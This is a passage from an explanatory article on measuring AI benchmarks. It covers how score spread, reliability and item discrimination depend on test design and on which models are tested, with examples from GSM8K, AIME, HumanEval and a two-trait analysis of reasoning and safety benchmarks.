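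PSCORE's use of a harmonic mean also widens its range, because a single very low value pulls a harmonic mean down sharply. Google's Gemma-3-4B, which has the lowest PSCORE, scored 0.011 on sticking to its answers. Its PSCORE is 0.065, but the ordinary average of its seven results is 0.375. With ordinary averages, the range across all the models would be about 0.45 instead of 0.65.

Park and Kim rightly treat the share of pairs separated as their main result and the range as a description. To check whether PSCORE's advantage comes only from its many items, they limited it to as many items as a single benchmark has, and it still separated 81% to 88% of pairs. But PSCORE uses each item in up to seven tests, so it still had far more answers than the single benchmark.

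### A larger variance with fewer levels

Suppose ten models take a benchmark of 500 items. On one version, five score 0% and five score 100%. On another, their scores are evenly spaced from 0% to 100%, about 11 points apart, which is enough to separate neighbours under every rule in the table above.

| Measure | Five at 0%, five at 100% | Evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation (points) | 50 | 32 |
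| Mean absolute deviation (points) | 50 | 28 |
| Discriminability Score | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Ferguson's delta | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Pairs separated | 25 of 45 | 45 of 45 |

All the measures based on distance favour the split, although it sorts the models into only two groups. The strata formula also favours it, because a score of 0% or 100% has an estimated error of zero, which makes both G and the number of strata infinite. For the evenly spaced scores the formula gives 25 strata, more than there are models. The formula measures how many levels could fit in the range of scores, and only a count of pairs or groups shows how the models are spread across that range.

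In 1945 Gulliksen pointed out that the variance of a test is greatest when half the takers get nothing right and the other half get everything right, a result that no examiner wants. His method for increasing variance was to choose items that correlate strongly and are similar in difficulty. Taken to the extreme, this leads to the same result, because every item then separates the same two groups. Rasch Measurement Transactions' *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* recounts how Ledyard Tucker worked out in 1946 that if items of equal difficulty had no noise, a person who passed one would pass them all.

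Beyond a certain point, making a test more reliable makes its scores a worse guide to ability. The psychologist Jane Loevinger named this the *attenuation paradox* in 1954. A calculation for a 100-item test shows the size of the effect, using Tucker's assumptions that ability follows a bell curve and every item is of average difficulty. The first column shows how closely each item tracks ability, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (everyone above average passes and everyone below fails).

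| How closely each item follows ability | Standard deviation of scores (points) | Reliability | Correlation between score and ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12.9 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 24.6 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 38.9 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 1.0 | 50.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The standard deviation and reliability increase from each row of the table to the next. The correlation with ability peaks near the second row and then falls, because scores cluster at both ends and the test no longer distinguishes good test-takers from excellent ones.

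Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied to Loevinger that an ordinary correlation exaggerates the problem because the relationship between score and ability is curved. With a suitable measure the paradox remains but is smaller, and Lord thought people greatly overestimated how often it occurs in real exams. The table supports part of this, since the loss is small until items follow ability very closely. Test theorists mostly carried on as before. Engelhard, in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, notes that Gulliksen left the problem out of his 1950 textbook.

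The paradox may affect AI benchmarks more than school exams, because benchmark developers often test models of very different sizes together, while students of the same age are fairly uniform in ability. A wider range of ability has the same effect as sharper items. If the standard deviation of ability tripled, an item in the second row would rise from 0.6 to 0.91, and the test would be close to the third row. Rasch users measure ability in logits, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. According to Rasch Measurement Transactions' *True-Score Reliability or Rasch Validity?*, ordinary scores follow ability less and less well once the standard deviation of ability exceeds 2 logits.

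### Sensitivity at each level of ability

Lord concluded from the dispute that any single coefficient for a whole group averages over very different test takers, so the basic question is how well a test discriminates for a particular decision about a particular person. Levine and Lord (1958) likewise note in *An Index of the Discriminating Power of a Test* that a reliability figure for the whole test generally does not hold at every point on the score scale.

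Like a clinical thermometer, a benchmark is precise only over a limited range. A sensitivity curve shows its precision at each level of ability by plotting the standard error of the estimated ability, which falls as the items' total information rises. *Assessing the discriminating power of item and test scores* (Ferrando, 2012) uses the term *fineness* for the size of the differences in ability that a score can detect.

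In the Rasch model, when n items all have the same difficulty and a model has a chance P of solving each, the information adds up to nP(1 − P), so:

standard error of ability = 1 / √( nP(1 − P) )

The curve is lowest where P is 50% and rises on both sides.

Benchmark developers can choose how difficult to make the items. The table compares two 500-item benchmarks, one with every item at a difficulty of 0 logits and the other with difficulties spread evenly from −4 to 4 logits.

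| Ability (logits) | Score, equal difficulties | Error in ability, equal difficulties | Score, spread difficulties | Error in ability, spread difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.09 | 50% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.14 | 73% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.34 | 91% | 0.18 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.90 | 98% | 0.37 |

With a fixed number of items, developers must choose between giving all items the same difficulty, which measures an average model more precisely, and spreading the difficulties out, which works much better for strong models.

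We can also count levels in each region by moving up the ability scale in steps of three standard errors. The benchmark with equal difficulties can distinguish about six levels between abilities of 0 and 2, three between 2 and 4, and one between 4 and 6. For the benchmark with spread difficulties, the counts are about five, four and three. Unlike strata, these counts do not depend on which models took the test. Rasch Measurement Transactions describes a count by Wright that serves the same purpose by giving the largest number of levels a test can identify in any group.

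A group of models with abilities from −6 to 6 would have a larger standard deviation of scores on the benchmark whose items are equally difficult, because most of the models would score near 0% or 100%. Choosing the benchmark with the wider spread would therefore mean choosing the one that is worse at separating the strongest models.

### Gaps in difficulty

A benchmark can also lack items in the middle of the ability range. Suppose half the items have a difficulty of −4 logits and half have a difficulty of 4. Models with abilities of −1.5 and 1.5 would score about 46% and 54%. If all the items had a difficulty of 0, the same models would score 18% and 82%.

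Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, looked for such gaps in 25 popular benchmarks. On most of these, they tested 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, with up to 32 attempts per item, and estimated each item's difficulty with a Rasch-type model. For agent benchmarks, they used the published results of 15 to 66 models. They then placed each benchmark's items on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and measured the largest gap between neighbouring items.

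They also proved a theorem about this largest gap for models that improve only on problems within a certain band of difficulty, by at least some fixed amount. If the band is no wider than the gap, it may contain no items, and then no statistical test can detect the improvement more often than it raises false alarms, however many times researchers repeat the benchmark. If the band is wider, it always contains at least one item, and enough repetitions will almost certainly reveal the improvement.

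Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.10. The largest was 0.217, on AMC23, a mathematics contest with 40 problems. On AIME 2025, the largest gap was 0.158, and its five largest gaps together covered almost half the scale.

If 30 items had difficulties drawn uniformly at random from the scale, the largest gap would average about 0.13, so AIME 2025's largest gap is unremarkable for a test of its length. HumanEval's largest gap is 0.165, much larger than the roughly 0.035 we would expect from 164 random items. A few extreme items could be responsible, since the scale runs from the easiest item to the hardest, and one very hard problem would stretch it.

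The theorem describes the worst case, and real progress is probably easier to detect. Under the Rasch model, which Sun and colleagues use to estimate difficulty, a model that becomes more able improves on every item, so its progress can't be confined to a difficulty range with no items. Such gaps therefore matter most when progress is uneven, for instance if training teaches a model one technique that only problems of middling difficulty require.

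One proposed way to fill gaps in a benchmark's item difficulties is to have a language model rewrite existing items until their estimated difficulty is near the middle of a gap, with experts checking the final items. Three new items per benchmark reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. Developers can therefore aim for a difficulty fairly accurately, but the researchers did not test whether the new items helped anyone notice real progress.

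### Ceilings

The size of the gaps does not show whether a benchmark is too easy, because its hardest item is always at 1, even if every leading model can solve it. A benchmark has a ceiling effect when models' scores bunch so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart.

A benchmark can have a ceiling effect and still spread models' scores very widely. Suppose six leading models score 95.0%, 95.4%, 95.8%, 96.2%, 96.6% and 97.0% on a benchmark of 500 items, and four weak models score 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. The standard deviation is 26 points. The reliability is above 0.99, the strata formula gives 23 levels, and the Discriminability Score is 0.28, above the minimum Qian and colleagues recommend.

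Chance could explain the differences among the six leaders, however. The standard error of a score of 96% on 500 items is 0.9 points. If six equally able models answered separate sets of questions, their highest and lowest scores would differ by 2.2 points on average, more than the 2 points here. For models that answer the same questions, Wang's approximation gives an average gap of 1.6 points, and a gap of 2.5 points or more would occur by chance about one time in 20. The benchmark separates 30 of the 45 pairs of models, but none of the 15 pairs of leaders.

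A harder benchmark could have the same standard deviation and be much more useful. If the leaders scored 50%, 55%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%, and the weak models 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, the standard deviation would again be 26 points. With 500 shared items, a 5-point gap between any two of these models would be significant, so the benchmark would separate all 45 pairs.

Real benchmarks show the same pattern. The Benchmark Health Index grades benchmarks partly on how widely they spread models' scores and partly on how much room is left below the maximum score. Two well-known tests do well on spread but badly on remaining room.

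| Benchmark | Models | Gap between 10th and 90th percentiles (points) | Discrimination | Anti-saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-bench Telecom | 25 | 64 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| AIME 2025 | 61 | 34 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 56 | 30 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Tau2-bench Telecom tests agents that help simulated customers of a telephone company. Its average score is 89% when stronger models count for more. The 90th and 10th percentiles are 64 points apart, and since the 90th cannot be above 100%, the 10th is at most 36%. A few weak results must therefore produce much of the spread, while the strong models score near the top. AIME 2025 has the same average, and its 10th percentile is at most 66%. It has only 30 problems, so a single attempt has a standard error of nearly 6 points at that average and can hardly rank the leading models.

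The contrast for AIME 2025 may be slightly too strong. When models can take a test with or without tools such as a calculator, Zhu and colleagues measure spread using only the scores without tools, but they account for gains from tools when measuring the remaining room for improvement.

They acknowledge that a benchmark can become more saturated without discriminating less, because if every score rises by the same amount, the spread stays the same while the room for improvement shrinks. Across their 158 benchmarks, the rank correlation between discrimination and anti-saturation was only 0.46. Their index includes both, yet it ranks AIME 2025 16th and Tau2-bench Telecom 20th, which is high for two tests with little left to measure among the best models.

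### Floors

A floor effect is the same problem at the low end of the scale. If we subtract each score in the ceiling example from 100, four models score between 40% and 70% and six between 3% and 5%. The standard deviation is still 26 points, but now the benchmark separates the strong models from one another and lumps the weak ones together. A buyer who wants the best model would much prefer this benchmark to the one with a ceiling, but a developer of small models that all score about 4% could not use it to tell which of them is better.

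On multiple-choice tests, the floor is the score from guessing, not zero. If six models guessed blindly on 500 four-option items, their scores would typically span about 5 points around 25%.

Hankins found a floor effect that reliability did not reveal. In a British survey, 14,761 people answered 12 questions about their mental health, each with four possible answers. One method scored the answers 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the other scored the two healthier answers 0 and the other two 1. Reliability was almost the same, at 0.88 and 0.89 respectively. But the second method gave the healthier 54% of people the same score of zero, so it could not distinguish among them, and its Ferguson's delta was 0.73, compared with 0.96 for the first.

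ZeroBench, a set of very hard questions about images, leaves models plenty of room to improve. Zhu and colleagues give it an anti-saturation score of 0.87, and the six models with published results have a weighted average score of only 14%. But its discrimination is 0.52, lower than the 0.55 of HumanEval, which is saturated.

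## Why spread depends on which models are tested

In the earlier example of a benchmark with a ceiling, four weak models account for nearly all the spread. Without them, the same 500 questions would give a standard deviation of 0.7 points instead of 26. Reliability and item discrimination also depend on which models are tested, so any of these figures computed on one set of models can be badly wrong for another.

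### Reliability in a narrower group

Statisticians call this effect range restriction. For reliability it follows from the definition, because the error variance is the observed variance times (1 − reliability). If measurement error is the same in a wide group of models and a narrow one, we can take the error variance from the wide group and divide it by the observed variance in the narrow group:

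reliability in the narrow group = 1 − (σ<sub>wide</sub>² / σ<sub>narrow</sub>²) × (1 − reliability in the wide group)

Here σ<sub>wide</sub> and σ<sub>narrow</sub> are the standard deviations of the scores in the two groups.

Suppose a benchmark has a reliability of 0.95 on a set of models whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The observed variance is 400 squared points, and error makes up 5% of it, or 20. Among the leading models, the standard deviation is only 5 points, so the observed variance is 25. Error still accounts for 20 of that, so reliability falls to 1 − 20/25 = 0.20.

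| Standard deviation of scores (points) | Reliability | Chance that two random models keep their order on a new set of items |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 7 | 0.59 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 56% |

The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve. This benchmark is only slightly better than a coin flip at ordering two randomly chosen leaders. It would need 76 times as many items to reach a reliability of 0.95 among the leaders, and 23 times as many to reach 0.85, the minimum that Frisbie reports for decisions about individuals.

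Conversely, adding one model that scores 60 points below the average of nine leaders raises the standard deviation from 5 points to 18.6 and the reliability from 0.20 to 0.94. A developer could therefore make a benchmark look highly reliable without changing any questions.

Measurement error usually differs between the two groups, because the variance of a mark, p(1 − p), shrinks as scores approach 100%. A benchmark with 106 items would fit the example if the wide group averaged 50%, giving that group a KR-21 of 0.95. The figure of 0.20 is then right for leaders who average about 69%. If the leaders averaged 90% with the same standard deviation of 5 points, it would be 0.67. But leaders that close to the maximum will often have a smaller standard deviation, because a high average leaves less room for real differences.

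### Item discrimination without the weak models

Item discrimination changes with the set of models tested. The table shows this for the small matrix, with item-rest correlations for models A to E and then for A, B and C alone.

| Item | All five models | Only A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | undefined |
| 2 | 0.61 | undefined |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.21 | 0.50 |

A, B and C all got items 1 and 2 right, so these items cannot separate them and their correlations are undefined. Item 4 looked faulty in the full group because the weak model E solved it. Without E, it is as good as item 3. Correlations from three models mean little, but the same arithmetic applies to larger groups.

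In principle, item response theory removes this dependence on which models are tested. It treats the slope of an item's curve, which is how quickly the chance of success rises with ability, as a property of the item, so a different group of models should give the same slope. But researchers can estimate the slope only if some of the models have abilities near the item's difficulty. If every available model fails an item, their scores contain no information about how quickly the chance of success would rise for stronger models.

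### Holding out the strongest models

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this problem in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. To find out whether item discrimination calculated from current models helps choose items for future ones, they split 70 models into two groups in two ways. In the first split, they held out the 14 best models and calculated item discrimination separately for these and for the weaker ones. In the second, they assigned models to the groups at random.

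Items that discriminated well among the weaker models often did not do so among the 14 strongest. The two groups agreed better when the models were split at random. On GSM8K and ARC Challenge, the two benchmarks used as illustrations, many items had a discrimination of zero in only one of the two strength groups. Some separated the strong models but were failed by all the weaker ones, and others separated the weaker models but were answered correctly by all the strong ones.

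Madaan and colleagues also tried to improve the benchmarks by removing up to 20% of the items, starting with those that discriminated least among the weaker models. The held-out models' standard errors fell slightly, but their average accuracy drifted, so the shortened benchmark could overstate the models' abilities. They advise against using item analysis for this purpose, partly because they found little or no benefit even with the random split.

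The contrast between the splits probably looks larger than it is, for two reasons. With 14 models, the correlation for an item unrelated to the others typically differs from zero by about 0.28, so the values for the strongest models are noisy. Closely related models may also have raised the agreement in the random split. Madaan and colleagues used 32 public models, so more than half of the 70 must come from their own collection of Llama-type models, all trained on the same mixture of text, and a random split puts some of these in each group. Neither reason explains the items with zero discrimination in one group, though. If all the weaker models fail an item, we cannot tell from their results how well it separates stronger ones.

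Shortened tests had a similar problem. A separate project, tinyBenchmarks, had used item response theory to select 100 items from each of several benchmarks. When Madaan and colleagues ranked their 70 models on these items, up to 12% of model pairs were in the opposite order from their ranking on the full benchmark. These reversals were relatively more common among the better models.

### Resampling the same pool of models

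The OpenEval paper, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, reports a more reassuring result for MMLU-Pro. As described earlier, item discrimination hardly changed when the researchers drew other sets of 72 models from a pool of 122. When they left out each of the 17 developers in turn, the new discrimination values had an average correlation of 0.997 with those from the full pool. Among the five largest developers, removing OpenAI's 21 models changed the values most, and the correlation was still 0.988.

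The results do not conflict, because the two tests measure different things. Drawing models at random from one pool keeps the mix of weak and strong models about the same, so it shows how much the values depend on which models of that general kind happened to be included. Holding out the strongest models changes the mix, so it shows whether the values would apply to models unlike those that produced them.

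The OpenEval test also compares groups that overlap heavily. The original 72 models are part of the pool of 122. Even without the 27 models from Qwen, the developer with the most models, 95 of the 122 remain, so a correlation close to 1 with the full pool is unsurprising. The two groups in Madaan and colleagues' test had no models in common.

MMLU-Pro's item values could therefore be stable for models like the 122 in the pool and still be a poor guide to the next generation of models. The OpenEval archive is open, so other researchers could check this by holding out the strongest models.

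### Two verdicts on GSM8K

GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, ranks very differently in two assessments of benchmarks. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimated an item response curve for each of 41,871 items in 11 benchmarks, and GSM8K had the second-highest average item discrimination. The Benchmark Health Index ranks it 140th out of 158.

Zhou and colleagues used 12 models, eight of them strong at the time, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5. They added four much weaker models, such as Gemma-2B and Vicuna-7B, because strong models alone would solve most items and hide differences between them. The Benchmark Health Index covers newer models, from 2025 and 2026. The ten with a GSM8K score average about 92%, with stronger models weighted more heavily.

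The obvious explanation is that GSM8K separates weak models from strong ones but no longer separates strong ones from each other. The two ranks measure different things, however:

- The rank of 2nd comes from the average slope of GSM8K's items.
- The rank of 140th comes from the index's overall grade, in which spread counts for only about a third. By the spread part alone, GSM8K would rank 119th.
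- The list of 158 also includes many newer and harder benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues did not test.

A fairer comparison uses only the ten benchmarks that appear in both studies. Among these, GSM8K ranks 2nd by item slope and 7th by the index's discrimination score, so its ranks still differ, but by less than 2nd and 140th. GPQA Diamond, by contrast, ranks last by item slope and 2nd by discrimination score. MATH ranks first on both.

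The choice of measure explains part of the difference even when the models stay the same. In Zhou and colleagues' results, GSM8K ranks last of the 11 benchmarks on item information and on headroom, which they measure by the slope of an item's curve at the ability of the best model. Ranking the benchmarks by discrimination almost reverses their ranking by information (rank correlation −0.82). They found that item difficulties rarely exceed 1.0, while the best models have abilities well above 3.0. Even steep items lose most of their information at such distances. An item with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 1 gives 7% as much information about a model with an ability of 3 as about one with an ability of 1.

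Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, offer a cleaner comparison because they change only the models, not the items or the measure. They ranked six models by overall performance on a benchmark and had each answer every item 20 times. If an item works as intended, the share of right answers should rise from the weakest model to the strongest. They flagged items on which this share fell by more than chance could easily explain, using a threshold that could wrongly flag about 5% of sound items. The table gives the share of flagged items for three sets of six models.

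| Benchmark | Qwen3 models | Qwen2.5 models | Models from several families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8.9% | 3.8% | 28.1% |
| MATH | 8.2% | 4.3% | 7.3% |
| GPQA | 56.3% | 48.2% | 57.6% |
| TriviaQA | 25.3% | 25.8% | 37.0% |

GSM8K looks nearly faultless when tested with one set of models and poor with another. This is probably because models from the same family, which differ mainly in size, improve at roughly the same things in the same order, while models from different families have different strengths. The verdicts on MATH and GPQA hardly depend on the set, and about half of GPQA's items are flagged every time. So some findings about a benchmark carry over from one model set to another, but researchers have to try several sets to find out which.

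### Spread with and without the weak models

Zhou and colleagues also measured how their four weak models affected the spread. They chose 400 items in several ways, scored the models on them with and without the weak ones, and compared each ranking with one from two websites where people vote on chatbots' answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The table shows standard deviations, converted from their variances.

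| Items | Standard deviation, all models (points) | Standard deviation, no weak models (points) | Agreement with voters, all models | Agreement with voters, no weak models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 41,871 | 20.8 | 3.2 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 400 at random | 20.5 | 2.6 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 400 with the highest discrimination | 42.9 | under 1 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 400 with the most information | 7.0 | 5.7 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

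Across all the models, the test made of the items with the highest discrimination spreads scores by far the most, and the test made of the most informative items spreads them the least. Without the weak models, the first test has almost no spread and the second has the most. The second test is also better when judged against the voters' ranking, whichever models we include.

If scores on the 400 random items average about 80%, the error variance is 4 squared points. Removing the weak models reduces the observed variance from 421 squared points to 7, which lowers the reliability given by the formula from 0.99 to about 0.4.

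The evidence for choosing items by information is limited. The values of tau imply that it comes from only seven strong models, or 21 pairs. Informative items ordered 18 of these pairs as the voters did, and random items ordered 13 that way. Zhou and colleagues also estimated the items' curves from the same models that they then ranked. They did not test whether the chosen items would separate later models, a question that Madaan and colleagues address with their held-out group.

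### Small model sets

Small model sets can make a benchmark look better than it is. HumanEval's perfect pair share in the Benchmark Health Index rests on only four models. The index's threshold for a real difference is 2% of the range, or about 0.3 points for HumanEval. Each of HumanEval's 164 problems is worth 0.6 points, so solving one extra problem is enough to pass the threshold.

If n models' scores fall at random between the lowest and the highest, the chance that every pair is more than 2% of the range apart is (1 − 0.02(n − 1))<sup>n − 2</sup>.

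| Models with a score | Chance of a perfect pair share |
|---|---|
| 3 | 96% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 7 | 53% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.02% |
| 51 or more | 0 |

When 51 models are ranked by score, there are 50 gaps between neighbours, and they cannot all be larger than a fiftieth of the range. Humanity's Last Exam has scores from 56 models, so it could not match HumanEval's pair share however good its questions were. None of the 24 benchmarks in the index with a perfect pair share has scores from more than seven models.

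The effect on the index as a whole seems modest. Zhu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.24 between a benchmark's discrimination score and the number of models that report it, so benchmarks with few models do not generally score higher. When they removed up to 60% of the models at random, the new ranking of benchmarks still had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the original. But random removal leaves the mix of weak and strong models roughly unchanged, as in the OpenEval check, so it cannot show the effect of leaving out one group.

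### Which scores developers publish

Most model sets are also self-selected. The Benchmark Health Index, for example, relies on developers' own reports, and developers choose which benchmarks to include. They may leave out a benchmark on which their model does badly, or one that has become too easy for a high score to be impressive. Zhu and colleagues found that benchmarks widely regarded as saturated appear less often in recent reports on leading models.

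These choices can change the spread of scores on the same benchmark in either direction. Suppose ten models score 50%, 55%, 60% and so on up to 95%, so the standard deviation is 14.4 points. If the developers of the four weakest models don't publish their scores, the standard deviation of the published scores is 8.5 points. It is also 8.5 if the four strongest models are missing instead. If only the two strongest and the two weakest models have published scores, it is 20.2.

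With the error variance of 20 squared points from the earlier example, the reliability would be 0.90 for all ten models, 0.73 for either the top six or the bottom six, and 0.95 for the four at the extremes. It is hard to tell how much selective reporting affects real figures, because the missing scores are unpublished.

Published scores may also come from different versions of the test. According to Zhu and colleagues, reports do not always include the prompts, settings or exact set of questions. Some of the gap between two models' scores may therefore reflect how their developers ran the benchmark.

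### Models that are nearly copies

The 70 models on a leaderboard are not all independent, because developers release several sizes and versions of one model, and outsiders adapt public models and release them under new names. In an extreme case, Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their random starting values. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.2 points on HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, and 0.8 points on ARC Challenge.

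Including near-copies can lower a benchmark's grade as well as raise it. Suppose a benchmark separates all 45 pairs among ten models. If evaluators add nine near-copies of one model, the benchmark cannot separate 45 of the resulting 171 pairs, those among that model and its copies. Its share of separated pairs falls from 100% to 74%. Copies of the weakest model would also lower the mean score and could widen the spread.

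Near-copies also make estimates look more precise than they are. The 72 models in OpenEval's original MMLU-Pro sample come from 14 developers and 20 model families, an average of 3.6 models per family. If, for illustration, responses to an item have a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the 72 models provide about as much information as 31 independent ones. For an item unrelated to the others, the discrimination value would then typically differ from zero by 0.18, compared with 0.12 for 72 independent models. The true correlation probably varies a lot from family to family.

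Takayama and Shimizu (2026) explain in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* why running the same models more often does not solve this problem. Repeated answers reduce the noise in a model's scores, but the precision of an item's estimated slope depends mainly on the number of distinct models tested. Their standard errors assume that different models are independent, and they warn that related models violate this assumption. The available models are also not a random sample of any larger population.

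Takayama and Shimizu suggest recording the probability each model gives to the right answer, not just whether its answer was right, to get more information from each model. In their simulations, adding models with recorded probabilities improved the estimates of items more efficiently than adding models with only right or wrong marks. But many commercial models do not provide these probabilities.

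### Choosing and reporting the model set

Researchers who publish a spread or reliability figure should say which models it applies to, because the relevant models depend on the decision. A company that wants the best available model needs figures for the leading models, while a developer of models for phones needs figures for small ones. The figure also needs a date, because the set of models keeps changing. When Zhu and colleagues added 16 models to their data in June 2026, 7 of their top 10 benchmarks stayed in the top 10. The part of their index that measures spread was less stable than the part that measures remaining room.

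Evaluators can also choose models by ability instead of using whatever scores are available. They might divide the models into bands from weak to strong and take the same number from each. Every item then has a fair chance of being tested on some models whose ability is close to its difficulty, which makes its discrimination easier to estimate. The overall spread would still be misleading, since it depends on how weak the models in the lowest band are, so it is better to give separate figures for each band.

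To keep one family from dominating, evaluators can include only one or two of its models, or repeat the analysis, leaving out a different developer's models each time, as OpenEval did. Repeating the analysis this way shows whether the result depends on one developer's models. It does not account for data that many developers share, such as public web pages.

The most useful single addition would be a separate figure for the spread among the strongest models, because a buyer choosing between them needs that rather than the spread across all models. Evaluators should pick these models by their results on other benchmarks. If they use the benchmark under examination, models that were lucky on its questions are more likely to be included. Zhu and colleagues already leave out the benchmark they are grading when they estimate each model's strength.

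Any estimate for leading models is uncertain because there are few of them. If eight leading models have a standard deviation of 5 points, a 95% interval for the standard deviation among models of that kind runs from 3.3 to 10.2 points. With the error variance of 20 squared points used above, the reliability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.81. Adding items would reduce the error variance, but only results from more leading models can narrow the interval for the standard deviation.

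## Spread on the wrong trait

A benchmark can have thousands of items, little noise and a sensible set of models, and still measure something other than the trait it is named after. A mathematics benchmark with convoluted wording, for example, might rank models mainly by how well they read.

A construct is the unobservable trait that a test's developers want to measure, such as multi-step mathematical reasoning for GSM8K. Validity is about how well the scores support the conclusions people draw about the construct, so the same scores can be valid for one purpose and not for another. For example, high GSM8K scores may be good evidence of a model's ability in school arithmetic but poor evidence of its ability in research mathematics.

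Statistics of spread cannot show whether a benchmark measures the intended trait, because they depend only on the scores. If we relabeled the small matrix of scores for models A to E from a reasoning test to a spelling test, its variance and reliability would stay the same.

The 1,000-item benchmark from the reliability discussion had a standard deviation of 8 points and a reliability of 0.96. Those real differences between models could come from the intended trait, from another trait, or from both. If the two traits are unrelated:

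correlation between score and intended trait = √( reliability × share of real variance from the intended trait )

| Share of real variance from the intended trait | Standard deviation (points) | Reliability | Correlation with the intended trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 8 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 0% | 8 | 0.96 | 0 |

Item discrimination does not help evaluators detect that a benchmark measures the wrong trait if every item has the same fault, because the items will still agree with one another. Evaluators need information from outside the scores, such as the content of the items or results on other tests.

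Navasardyan and Davtyan audited 12 spatial benchmarks and calculated the first principal component of the scores, the weighted combination that captures the most variation between models. It explained 55.2% of the variance, and all 12 benchmarks contributed to it in the same direction. The component could have reflected spatial skill or general capability, and the 12 sets of scores weren't enough to tell which. So they compared it with the models' results on nine general tests, including document reading and science questions. The rank correlation was 0.95, which suggests that the suite mostly ranks models by general capability.

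### Two traits behind sixteen benchmarks

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), from a non-profit research institute, looks for mismatches by analysing many benchmarks together. It uses multidimensional item response theory, which gives each test taker several abilities and each item a separate slope for each ability. With two abilities, the usual form is:

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(a<sub>1</sub>θ<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>θ<sub>2</sub> − d)</sup>)

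Here θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> are the abilities, a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> are the slopes, and d sets the item's difficulty. If a<sub>2</sub> is zero, the second ability has no effect on the chance of a right answer.

The researchers used the results of 100 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Developers use six of these benchmarks to test general reasoning and ten to test safety, but the researchers did not give the method this information. The method found two dominant traits, which the researchers identified as general reasoning and safety. The same two appeared each time they repeated the analysis. The table gives the correlation of eight benchmarks' scores with each trait.

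| Benchmark | Stated purpose | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| GPQA | Reasoning | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | Safety | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| ToxiGen | Safety | 0.40 | −0.32 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | −0.89 | 0.21 |

Ai2 counts HarmBench's −0.90 as strong alignment with safety, so the minus sign presumably only reflects which way the safety scale runs. Reversing the sign of every model's safety ability and every item's safety slope would not change any of the statistical model's predictions.

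BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. One question, about a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber, probes age bias, but answering it also requires keeping track of who did what and reasoning from the evidence. Based on the squared correlations, general reasoning can account for 72% of the variance in BBQ scores, and the safety trait for less than 1%. A low score may therefore reflect weak reasoning more than prejudice.

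WMDP tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. Its scores correlate strongly and negatively with general reasoning because Ai2's scoring counts refusing or failing to give the dangerous answer as success. A stronger model can answer more of the questions correctly, so it scores lower. WMDP spreads models widely, but a model could rank first just by getting the answers wrong. Many of its items would also have negative discrimination when measured against a reasoning test, although they work as their developers intended.

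Different parts of one benchmark can also measure different traits. HarmBench's requests for phishing emails correlate with the safety trait much more than its requests for copyrighted song lyrics do. WildJailbreak's 2,250 items include 250 harmless prompts to catch models that refuse too often, and these tend to measure general reasoning.

Two traits describe the data fairly well. BenchMIRT predicted with 79% accuracy whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly, compared with 70% for a method that uses only the model's average on the benchmark. But the average did slightly better at ranking models on held-out questions. Ai2 also notes that all 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier, and that another mix of benchmarks could produce other traits.

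This last limit matters for BBQ. The benchmarks that follow the safety trait most closely test responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and other harmful requests. BBQ's low correlation with the safety trait shows that it does not measure this kind of refusal. It may still measure social bias as a third trait, which a two-trait statistical model cannot represent. Bias itself could also decline as reasoning improves.

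The names of the traits can also be disputed. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) objects that exploratory methods find traits in the data and researchers interpret them afterwards, so the data cannot prove the interpretation wrong. It proposes specifying in advance which items should depend on which trait, following the benchmark designers' plan, and then testing whether the data fit. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) ran into the same difficulty with HarmBench. It showed that one trait was not enough to explain models' results but could not identify the others. BenchMIRT's names have better support than most, because the traits it found largely match two groups of benchmarks that developers had already built for different purposes.

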